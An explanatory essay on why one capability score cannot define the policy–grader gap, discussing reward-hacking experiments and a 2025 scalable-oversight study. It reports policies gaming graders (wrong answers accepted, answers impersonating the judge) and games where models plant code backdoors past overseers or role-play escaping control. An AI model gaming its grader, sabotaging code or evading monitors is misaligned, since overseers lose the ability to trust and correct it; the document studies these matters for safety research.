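# Why a single capability score cannot define a policy–grader gap

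## What the policy–grader gap is supposed to measure

A policy–grader gap is the difference in ability between an AI model in training, called the policy, and the model, program or person that scores its work, called the grader. Researchers also call the grader a judge, a verifier, a reward model or an overseer. The idea applies to the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of answer that scored well.

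*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts graders by where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict their choices. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the people. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. Each of these graders reduces the complicated question of whether an answer is good to a simple score, and each can give a bad answer a high score.

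### Training on a grader's scores

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran the procedure on a small scale. One of the policies was a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which Wang had first trained on 2,000 worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. One of the graders was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. The grader received each problem and answer, without the correct result, and judged whether the final answer was right. Wang converted the strength of its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm compared each score with the average for that problem's eight answers, then changed the policy's parameters to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less so. Training ran for at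 least 150 steps with a frozen grader, meaning one that is not updated while the policy trains.

Nothing in that loop depends on the correct answer. One problem asks how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. At step 57, the policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but it added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The grader scored this answer 0.82 and accepted it. A score that high leads the algorithm to favor similar answers, unless the other seven answers scored even higher.

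Reward hacking occurs when such errors add up and the policy raises the grader's score without a matching rise in quality, or while quality falls. Detecting it requires a gold standard, which is the correct verdict or the best available substitute. Experimenters use the gold standard to check the grader, not to train the policy. For school arithmetic, it is the reference answer. In Wang's pair, 150 steps of training raised the share of held-out answers that the grader accepted from 66% to 78%, while the share that was correct stayed at 61%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment in which acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

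A rising score with falling quality is the clearest sign of hacking, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against defining hacking this way, because a policy may exploit a flaw from the start or, like Wang's, gain score while quality stays flat. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, is a more direct measure. For Wang's policy and grader, it rose from about 22% before training to 54% over steps 101 to 150. The grader was the same model throughout, but the policy's wrong answers had drifted towards the kind the grader accepts.

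Gold standards also make errors. Wang's gold standard was a program that extracts the final number from an answer. A check of 300 answers that the program had marked wrong and the grader had accepted found that the program had misread 17. Creative writing has no reference answers, so Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a large model trained on readers' votes as the gold standard. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family. A figure for hacking is therefore only as accurate as its gold standard, and figures based on different standards are hard to compare.

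A policy can fool a grader by means other than a fluent wrong sum. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on harder mathematics problems and found that it inserted remarks impersonating the judge into its answers. About 90% of answers contained such remarks 30% of the way through training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes exploiting a learned grader from fitting a test suite's visible cases, tampering with the environment where code runs, and neglecting whatever the grader does not measure. It advises against pooling these into one rate.

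### The popular claim, and the uses of a number

Kenton and colleagues state the popular claim that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues start from much the same premise and try to explain why hacking gets worse as models get smarter. The claim is intuitive because a policy that knows more mathematics than its grader can make mistakes that the grader cannot see, and a more capable policy should learn sooner which mistakes those are. Graders weaker than the policy are also likely to be common, because a developer training a new, stronger model will often have only the previous generation to grade it.

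The evidence that a wider policy–grader gap leads to more hacking is more mixed than the paper suggests. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge made hacking faster. But they weakened it by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. This widens the gap but also makes the judge worse, so we cannot tell which of the two made hacking faster. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, points the other way. It measures hacking as the difference between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests, and more capable models showed smaller differences, though even the strongest did not reach zero. Weak and strong models both did well on the visible tests, but the weak ones wrote worse programs, so the measure picks up incompetence as well as exploitation.

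Why would anyone want to put a number on the gap? One reason is to forecast hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to predict how far developers can safely optimise against a learned grader. They let a large reward model play the part of human raters, trained smaller graders on its verdicts, and trained policies against those. The true reward followed the curve

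R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). R rises at first, peaks, and then falls. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), so anyone who knows α and β for a grader knows roughly where to stop. In these experiments α was nearly the same for every grader, and β shrank as the grader grew, which means that larger graders lasted longer.

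Developers also measure the gap to decide when to replace the grader. Gao and colleagues worked out that if a developer splits the same training into k stages, with a freshly trained grader for each, the final true reward rises by βd log k, provided that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and the distances add up. The decision matters most where no gold standard exists because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer without correct labels cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so cannot choose a stopping point. Safety researchers also want to use the gap to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) want this probability to be comparable to the numerical risk limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

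The forecasting formula of Gao and colleagues contains no gap. Its coefficients depend on the grader, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for a policy of 1.2 billion parameters as for one of 6 billion. They tried only those two sizes, and they thought their models too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) doesn't use a gap either. Its forecast grows with the square root of either the policy's distance budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the grader's training data, whichever is smaller. A gap is easier to obtain than such formulas, because it needs only two scores that somebody has usually published already, whereas fitting a curve takes a gold standard and a series of training runs.

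Three kinds of score are in common use. The oldest is parameter count. Gao and colleagues varied their graders from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and Raychev and colleagues varied both sides, with graders up to 14 billion and policies up to 8 billion. The second is benchmark accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test. *SpecBench* uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and describes it as a coarse proxy. The third is the rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues use it as their measure of general ability. MMLU accuracy and Arena ratings are general scores, single numbers for a model's overall ability, and people who use parameter count this way treat size as one too. The scalar gap is the policy's general score minus the grader's.

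### The claim in exact form

To define the gap by one number is to claim more than that hacking tends to increase with it. Write P for a policy, G for a grader, and H(P, G) for the course that hacking takes when P trains against G under a fixed recipe (the same algorithm, learning rate and number of steps). The scalar claim is that there is a score c, one number for each model, and a function f, the same for all pairs, such that

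H(P, G) = f(c(P) − c(G)).

If two policy–grader pairs have equal differences in c, the policies must then hack their graders equally fast and equally far. Suppose c is the Arena rating. Under the claim, a policy at 1300 with a grader at 1200 is the same case as a policy at 1500 with a grader at 1400, so watching the weaker pair train is enough to predict what happens with the stronger one.

"Fast" and "far" also need definitions, and Wang gives usable ones. Both use the rise in the false acceptance rate since the start of training, as a fraction of the most it could have risen. How fast a grader is hacked is the step at which this fraction first reaches 0.3 and stays there for two successive measurements. How far it is hacked is the fraction's average late in training. For the pair in the pictures example, the values are about 45 steps and 0.41. If the scalar claim holds, every pair with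 the same gap should have values close to these.

The gap depends on how c is chosen. Compare a policy of 1 billion parameters and a grader of 2 billion with a policy of 4 billion and a grader of 8 billion. The two gaps are equal by ratio, but the second is four times the first by subtraction, so anyone who measures c by size must specify the scale before the claim predicts anything. The gap also depends on when it is measured. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy started slightly below the judge at solving the problems and overtook it after a little training, so the sign of the gap changed during the run. Wang also tries a gap in skill, which compares the grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the policy's ability to solve the problems. That may well be a better measure, but it uses a different test for each side, so it is no longer one score c applied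 to both.

For the scalar claim to hold with a general score, four things have to be true:

1. A general score converts into domain skill, meaning ability at the kind of task in question, in the same way for every task.
2. Skill at a task carries over to grading it.
3. Exploit skill, the ability to get wrong or poor work accepted by a particular grader, follows from the same score.
4. Only the difference between the scores matters, and not which two models make up the pair.

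Suppose a policy rates 100 points above its grader. If 100 points give a large advantage in mathematics and almost none in fiction, the same gap will go with different amounts of hacking in the two subjects, and f will need a separate version for each. Even if 100 points give the same advantage in every subject, the grader's job is to check answers, not produce them, and the grader in the pictures example missed an arithmetic error that a pocket calculator would have caught. A model that solves most problems of a given kind may check them less carefully than a weaker solver does.

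The policy's side has the same difficulty. A policy hacks a grader through its ability to produce work that this grader wrongly accepts, and reinforcement learning can increase that ability without making the policy better at the task. In Wang's pair, it did so while accuracy stayed the same. A score measured before training, on a test with no grader to fool, would still have to predict that ability.

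The requirement about differences can fail even if all the others hold. It is built into the Elo system behind the Arena figures, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of 10 in 11 whether the players are beginners or masters. That is an assumption about contests, and it may not hold for training against a grader. Two weak models could behave differently from two strong ones the same number of points apart. The particular models could matter too, since a grader that makes the same mistakes as the policy will accept them more readily than an equally able grader with different weaknesses.

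Someone who gives up the scalar claim can still hold that larger gaps go with more hacking on average, with exceptions that nobody can identify beforehand. That would justify extra checks on a run with a large gap, but it would not determine the step at which to stop. To be worth using, the gap would also have to predict hacking better than the grader's score alone.

The gap may also rank pairs correctly within one task and one model family, which is a much weaker claim than the scalar one. With only one task, no uniform conversion across subjects is needed, and f only has to be increasing. That is enough for a developer choosing between a 3-billion and a 7-billion-parameter grader from the same family, and Wang found, in each of three families, that the larger grader was fooled less deeply. But the policy stays the same in such a comparison, so ranking the graders by gap gives the same order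 as ranking them by their own scores. A correct ranking is therefore equally good evidence for a rule that ignores the policy.

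## How the 2025 oversight-game study converts general skill into oversight success

To estimate how likely oversight is to succeed, we need a rule that turns two models' scores into a probability. Engels and colleagues proposed one in April 2025, in a paper they revised that October and published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They studied scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They had language models play games where one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it, then worked out how the chance of winning depends on the models' Chatbot Arena ratings.

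In these games, the overseer corresponds to the grader and the adversary to the policy, but nobody trains either of them. The adversary is prompted to misbehave and never learns from the overseer's verdicts. The study therefore estimates how often oversight works in a single game, not how fast or how far a policy hacks its grader over a training run. It is still a good test of whether a single capability score can define the gap, because single games are the simpler case. If a difference in general ratings cannot determine who wins a game, it is unlikely to determine the course of a training run.

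### Two ratings for each model

The paper calls the overseer the Guard and the adversary the Houdini. In a blog post about the work, Engels and colleagues say they had 15 language models play each game in every pairing, with each model taking both roles. The results for each game form a 15-by-15 table, where the entry in row i and column j is the share of games that model i won as Guard against model j as Houdini.

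They then summarized each table with the Elo formula, which comes from chess. Every model received two role ratings: E_O for its play as overseer and E_A for its play as adversary. The formula gives the probability that an overseer beats an adversary:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 100 points behind wins 36% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9.1%. Every additional 400 points behind multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten. Adding the same number to all the ratings doesn't change these probabilities. The 400 and the 10 are arbitrary conventions from chess.

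A fitting procedure picks the ratings whose predictions come closest to the observed win rates, so 30 ratings replace 225 win rates. The ratings summarize the win rates accurately only if an overseer's rating applies equally well against every adversary, which may not be true.

The study gives each model two ratings rather than a single score. A model may be good at spotting deception and poor at deceiving, or the reverse, and the game results determine both ratings.

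### The Double ReLU curve

The role ratings cover only the 15 models that played, so to say anything about other models, Engels and colleagues had to relate role ratings to Arena ratings, which they describe as an imperfect but reasonable measure of general ability. They argue that the relationship has three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, and small improvements do not help, much as a toddler loses every game of chess. Above that level, more ability brings better play. Once play is as good as it can get, further ability adds nothing, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

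They wrote this as a curve with two flat stretches and a straight slope between them. With g for the general rating and E(g) for the role rating,

E(g) = E₁ + α[ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. When g is below g₁, both terms are zero and the role rating stays at E₁. Between g₁ and g₂, only the first term is active, and the role rating rises by α points for each general point. Above g₂, both terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays fixed and the role rating levels off at E₂ = E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁). The study calls this curve a Double ReLU and acknowledges that the middle stretch, drawn straight for simplicity, may actually bend.

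Under this curve, the effect of gaining 100 general points depends on the model's starting general score. Suppose that in some game E₁ is 1000, the slope begins at 1100 and ends at 1300, and α is 2. A model that improves from 1000 to 1100 on the general scale gains no role points, one that improves from 1150 to 1250 gains 200, and one that improves from 1350 to 1450 gains none.

To check the shape, Engels and colleagues used Counting-to-21, a game in which all three phases should appear. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does. The researchers gave the rules to language models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and had the programs play one another. The role ratings were flat for the weaker models, rose with general rating in the middle,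 and leveled off once models had found the winning strategy. Among the strongest models, the first player's ratings were higher than the second player's, as expected.

Some weaker models did not fit the pattern, which Engels and colleagues attribute to the Arena ratings, since these may partly measure what people like in an answer. The check supports the general shape, but only for a game with a known perfect strategy. In most oversight tasks, nobody knows what perfect play would be or how far current models are from it. For the later games, Engels and colleagues therefore chose between a straight line and a version that levels off, rather than fitting the whole curve. They made this choice with the Akaike information criterion, a statistical rule that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

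### The four games and who wins them

The table gives the winning condition for each game and how the two role ratings change as models' general ratings rise.

| Game | The overseer wins if | Overseer's rating | Adversary's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | the villagers vote out the hidden Mafia player | rises, and more steeply | rises |
| Debate | the judge picks the true answer | rises | flat |
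| Backdoor Code | the sabotage does not work, or the overseer flags it | rises | rises more steeply, from a lower start |
| Wargames | the AI character has not escaped after five rounds | rises | mostly flat |

In the study's version of the party game Mafia, five villagers play against one Mafia member whose identity they don't know. The Mafia member removes a player each night, and each day everyone discusses and votes to remove a suspect. The Mafia member wins when only one villager is left. General ability helped both roles but helped the villagers more, which suggests that in this game ability improves detection more than deception. Engels and colleagues tried only this line-up and say that more Mafia members or players of mixed strength could change the result.

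In Debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. The judge is the overseer, and the debaters are the adversary. The main results use TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. More capable judges picked the correct answer more often, but using more capable debaters didn't change the judges' accuracy. Engels and colleagues expected this because the same model plays both debaters, so a stronger model argues both the true and the false answer more skillfully. The result is encouraging for debate as an oversight method, but it doesn't show that a strong debater arguing for the false answer is harmless when the model arguing for the truth is weaker.

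The study repeated the debates with other sets of questions. The pattern was similar on QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages, and PrOntoQA, which tests logical deduction. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, neither role improved much with general rating. The players and rules stayed the same, so the slope depends on the questions as well as the game.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary alters a working program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on one particular input. The adversary wins if the alteration meets both conditions and the overseer does not flag it. Overseers had the advantage, and even the strongest adversaries did not significantly exceed 50% success against the weakest overseers. But adversaries gained more from general ability than overseers did. If both trends continue, some future model will be better at sabotage than at catching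 it.

Engels and colleagues found that stronger models scored higher as adversaries because they more often produced alterations that worked. Among working alterations, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. The adversary rating therefore rose through programming skill rather than skill at deceiving the overseer. Because the rating combines both skills, even a rating specific to this game is a poor measure of exploit skill.

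In the role-play game Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape the control of a fictional company, and another plays the monitor. A third, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI has escaped. Each pair played 50 games, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part. Models with greater general ability were better monitors. The paper describes the adversary's rating as mostly constant, while the blog post describes it as rising slowly, with a much looser fit. Engels and colleagues found that models of all strengths used a similar mix of strategies, which may be why stronger adversaries did not win more.

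The rules and the narrator also affect how often the adversary wins. In an earlier version of the paper, Engels and colleagues say they tried to make adversaries' success depend more on their ability, for example by telling the narrator to be strict, but this made little difference. They add that pretending to escape in a game is very different from escaping, so the games' high escape rates are not evidence about real systems.

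### The same 400 points in two games

An invented example shows how the curves affect a scalar gap. Suppose an overseer has a general rating of 1000 and an adversary has one of 1400. The overseer's role rating is 1000 in both game A and game B. The adversary's role rating is 900 + 0.25(g − 1000) in game A and 1000 + (g − 1000) in game B, where g is its general rating.

In game A the adversary's role rating is 900 + 0.25 × 400 = 1000, which equals the overseer's, so the overseer wins 50% of the time. In game B the adversary's role rating is 1000 + 400 = 1400, which puts the overseer 400 role points behind, and it wins 9.1% of the time. The general gap is 400 points in both games, so the gap alone is not enough to predict the result.

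One might reply that a gap could still work within a single game, with a separate function for each. The straight parts of the curves show when that is true. Write the overseer's role rating as a_O + m_O·g, where g is its general rating, and the adversary's as a_A + m_A·h, where h is its general rating. The general gap is D = h − g, and the difference in role ratings is

E_A − E_O = (a_A − a_O) + m_A·D + (m_A − m_O)·g

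The first term is a constant for the game. The middle term is the general gap multiplied by the adversary's slope. The last term depends on the overseer's strength, regardless of the gap, and disappears only if the two slopes are equal, which they generally were not in the four games. Under the study's fits, a scalar gap therefore does not determine the outcome even within one game.

The same gap in general rating can give the overseer quite different chances of winning. Suppose the adversary's role rating is 1000 whatever its general rating, as in Debate, and the overseer's role rating equals its general rating. An overseer with a general rating of 1000 then wins 50% of the time against an adversary at 1400, while an overseer at 1200 wins 76% of the time against an adversary at 1600. If the adversary's slope is steeper, as in Backdoor Code, raising both general ratings by 200 lowers the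 overseer's chances. With a slope of 1 for the adversary and 0.5 for the overseer, those chances fall from 9.1% to 5.3%.

None of this refutes Engels and colleagues, who never claim that the raw gap is enough. They fit a separate curve for each role in each game, and the general gap affects the result only through those curves. Once the arbitrary zero point of the ratings is fixed, a pair of full Double ReLU curves has seven parameters and a pair of straight lines has three. They advise practitioners to assume that role ratings rise in a straight line with general ratings, and to measure the slope for each role in the oversight method at hand before doing any calculations.

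The 2025 oversight-game study also recommends choosing methods in which the overseer starts ahead and gains a lot from general ability, while the adversary gains little from it. That advice would be pointless if the capability gap alone decided the outcome, because every method would then do equally well at a given gap.

### Chains of overseers

Nested scalable oversight divides a wide gap into smaller steps. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the model the developer wants to control. Every step must succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Engels and colleagues space the models evenly and look for the number of steps n that gives the highest product. Uneven spacing might do better, so they treat their results as a lower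 bound on what a chain can achieve.

More steps make each one easier, since the adversary is closer to its overseer, but they also add chances to fail. In the simplest case, where both slopes are 1, the probability is

p(n) = (1 + 10^((R − D + D/n)/400))^(−n)

where D is the general gap between the first overseer and the final adversary, and R is the gap between their role ratings. The quantity R − D is the advantage that an adversary has over an overseer with the same general rating, and it is negative when the game favors overseers.

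Suppose the general gap D is 400 points and the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal general rating, so that R is 0. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With three, each succeeds 82% of the time but the chain only 56%, so two steps are best. If neither role has an advantage, R is 400, and a second step lowers the chance of success from 9.1% to 5.8%. With slopes of 1, a single step is best whenever R is at least as large as D. When the game strongly favors overseers, the best number of steps approaches D·ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, this gives 8.6, and the best whole number is 9.

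In the study, chains become more likely to succeed as the general gap D grows, provided the role gap R stays fixed. In the example with R at 0, doubling D to 800 raises the best chain's success rate from 58% with two steps to 88% with five. R can stay the same as D grows only if the game favors overseers more strongly, and a chain turns that advantage into many easy steps. Without knowing the other parameters, one can therefore wrongly take a larger general gap to mean that oversight is harder.

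### The estimates at a gap of 400 points

Using the lines fitted for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain across a general gap of 400 points succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These are the numbers people quote from the study. The website of IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, says in its summary that "Debate looks workable" and the other three games do not.

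That comparison is unreliable. In Debate the judge chooses between two answers, so a judge that tossed a coin would be right half the time. An estimate of 51.7% could describe a single judge that is barely better than a coin, or two judges in a row that are each right about 72% of the time, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone. The other games have no such built-in 50%. Wins depend on the number of villagers in Mafia and on the narrator in Wargames. In Backdoor Code, an overseer that never flagged anything would still win whenever the sabotage didn't work.

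To say that one oversight method is better than another, one would have to compare each with the result of guessing in the same game, and then ask how much harm each kind of failure would do. Engels and colleagues make a similar point about harm in the earlier version of their paper, noting that even a failure rate below 1% could be disastrous if a model were editing a national security organization's code.

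The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The Arena ratings in the blog post run from 1103, for Llama 3.2 3B, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT-4o, so the widest gap between any two listed models is 274 points. The estimates for a 400-point gap extend the study's straight lines and assume that every model falls exactly on them and that neither role ever levels off. They also set any slightly negative slope to zero. Such choices change the estimates only slightly, as the earlier version of the paper gives 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames.

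The assumption that nothing levels off is hardest to defend in Backdoor Code, where an adversary wins only if its sabotage works and gets past the overseer. If half of its attempts work and the overseer misses 60% of those, the adversary wins 30% of games. A stronger adversary whose attempts all work would win 60%. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models are no better at getting past the overseer, so the gains would stop there and the overseer would still win 40% of games. A straight line has no such limit, so the estimate of 10.0% may be too pessimistic about overseers, unless still stronger models also begin to hide their work better.

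Debate's success rate in a single step also has a floor, because a judge who tossed a coin would still be right half the time. According to the blog post, the success rate for these games is near zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points. If that includes Debate, it cannot be right for a single step. The Double ReLU curve has a lower plateau for such cases, but the estimates don't include it.

### Stated limits and objections

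Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple. The sabotage in Backdoor Code consists of small changes to single files, often obvious to a human reader, whereas real attacks may be spread over many files. In Debate, they assume that the debaters oppose each other, although advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. They simulated single steps of oversight and multiplied the probabilities, which is correct only if the steps are independent. A flaw that one overseer misses could make the next overseer less reliable, and the chain would then fail more often than they calculated.

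The study's adversaries are also weaker than they might be, because they misbehave only when a prompt asks them to. Engels and colleagues considered training models to deceive, but outsiders cannot retrain the many proprietary models they tested. Prompting let them compare a wide range of models but may underestimate a truly adversarial one. A curve fitted to prompted adversaries also leaves out any skill a policy gains by training against its grader.

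A reader of the blog post asked whether debate is limited by the judge's own alignment and resistance to deception, and the results suggest that it largely is. In Debate, the judge's rating is the one that changes with general ability, so success depends mostly on how well the judge resists a persuasive wrong answer. The fit assumes that this resistance increases with Arena rating, which matches the tested models but might not hold for a judge that debaters have learned to manipulate.

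Engels and colleagues hope eventually to estimate the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who by a popular account estimated the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They also define a control half-life, the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to one half. If each instance of oversight succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the half-life would be 69 instances. The estimates from the four games are far too low to support such a calculation, and they leave open whether scalable oversight will work in practice.

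The study proposes applying its method to real training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. It suggests treating fine-tuning on a weaker model's labels as another game, with its own win rates and role ratings. This would extend the method to the policy–grader gap itself, but it would require many pairs of models trained under one recipe, a gold standard for deciding who won, and a decision about when in the run to declare a winner. Even then, the general rating could not predict results without a new pair of curves.

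## How far one general score predicts skill in a particular domain

Oversight games are unusual tasks, which may be why Engels and colleagues needed a new pair of curves for each one. Mathematics, code and factual knowledge are closer to what general scores are meant to measure, so a single score is more likely to predict skill in them. The best evidence for a single score is that language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

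### One dominant factor

Two statistical methods reduce this agreement to a single number. Both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many components as benchmarks. Together, the components account for all the variance (the spread of the scores). With ten benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance ranges from about a tenth if the benchmarks are unrelated to all of it if they agree perfectly.

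To see what a large share means, suppose models take a mathematics test and a coding test, and their averages over the two have a standard deviation of 15 points. Each model also leans towards one subject, scoring a few points above its average there and the same number below in the other. If the leans have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to the averages, the first component is the average, and its share of the variance is 15²/(15² + 5²) = 90%.

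Factor analysis assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus an error specific to that benchmark. The weights are called loadings. To decide how many factors or components to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only those that explain more variance than would be expected in random tables of the same size.

In three 2026 studies, parallel analysis kept only one factor or component, which accounted for most of the variance in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, with a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on twelve benchmarks, four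 of which imitate paid work, and found that the first component accounted for 79.4%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives 40–60% as the typical figure for human cognitive tests.

These results are the main argument for a single general score. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Models score higher on it if they do better on harder benchmarks.

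### Models of similar strength

A share of variance describes a whole population of models, ranging from weak to strong. If we keep the leans in the invented example but pick models closer together in ability, so that the standard deviation of their averages is 5 points instead of 15, the first component's share falls from 90% to 50% through selection alone. A policy and its grader often come from neighboring generations or the same family, so the narrower population is more relevant.

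Much of the spread in model scores in the real studies comes from differences in release date. Epoch AI, in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Krakauer estimated this effect by fitting a straight-line trend over release dates to each benchmark and analyzing what was left. Release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Subtracting the trends cut the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so the general factor does not just reflect newer models being better.

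Krakauer also looked at models released close together, using four of the five benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next seven, and 64% for four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer infers that developers have begun to specialize. That may be right, but four models are too few for a significance test, and a narrower spread of ability would also lower the share.

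Model size has a similar effect to time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance, and parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Controlling for parameter count lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlation was 0.93 for two subtasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list, but only 0.11 between Sports Understanding and the puzzle Web of Lies.

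### The choice of benchmarks

The general factor also depends on which benchmarks go into the table. Five algebra tests would produce an almost perfect general factor that did not predict skill at writing fiction. Haznitrama and colleagues, who chose widely used benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models, see their 75% as a limitation of current evaluation, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Zhu fixed the selection rule before looking at any scores, but the scores came from a leaderboard whose operator had already chosen the benchmarks. Zhu also left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it.

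Haznitrama and colleagues also tested ten models on puzzles from human intelligence tests, in which the model completes a pattern of figures shown as an image. Scores on the puzzles were almost unrelated to the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). With so few models, the correlation is a rough estimate, but it suggests that adding different kinds of tests could weaken the general factor considerably.

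Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This correlation comes from a separate comparison of six benchmarks, because the five behind the 90% figure don't include MMLU-Pro. Only recent models have MMLU-Pro scores, and a correlation in that comparison could be based on as few as five models, so coding and knowledge may be less independent than 0.04 suggests.

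The second component accounts for 7% of the variance across the five benchmarks. It separates GSM8K and HumanEval from GPQA Diamond and the competition problems of the MATH benchmark. Krakauer describes the first pair as tests of execution and the second as tests of reasoning. The component is well below the size that random data would produce, so the split may be noise.

Krakauer then subtracted the first component from every score. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, which Krakauer reads as trade-offs between skills. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's remainders add up to almost zero, so the correlations between benchmarks must average about −0.25 if the remainders vary equally. Krakauer found an average of −0.24. The subtraction doesn't determine which pairs stay positive,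 though, and the execution tests were still positively correlated (0.53), as were the reasoning tests (0.59).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component of borderline significance. Models that score high on it do well on agentic tasks, which take many steps and use tools, and badly on vision and perhaps mathematics. If the component is real, two models with the same general score can differ in a way that matters for grading code or proofs.

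### A test of prediction

Zhu examined whether variation outside the general factor helps predict particular skills. Before the analysis, Zhu fixed four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, and their thresholds.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | more than 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | supported |
| That factor follows release date | date predicts at least 30% of it, and more than of any other factor | 50.5%, the most of any factor | supported |
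| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | a fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points | failed |
| The four economic benchmarks then form their own factor | parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40, and more than on any other | only one factor kept | failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | a gain clearly above zero, and in most of the four benchmarks | 3 of 4 clearly improved | supported, but only with linear models |

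The fall of 14.9 points is close to the threshold but very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per reasoning setting, the fall was 24.1 points. The economic benchmarks did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, but no statistical criterion supported using three.

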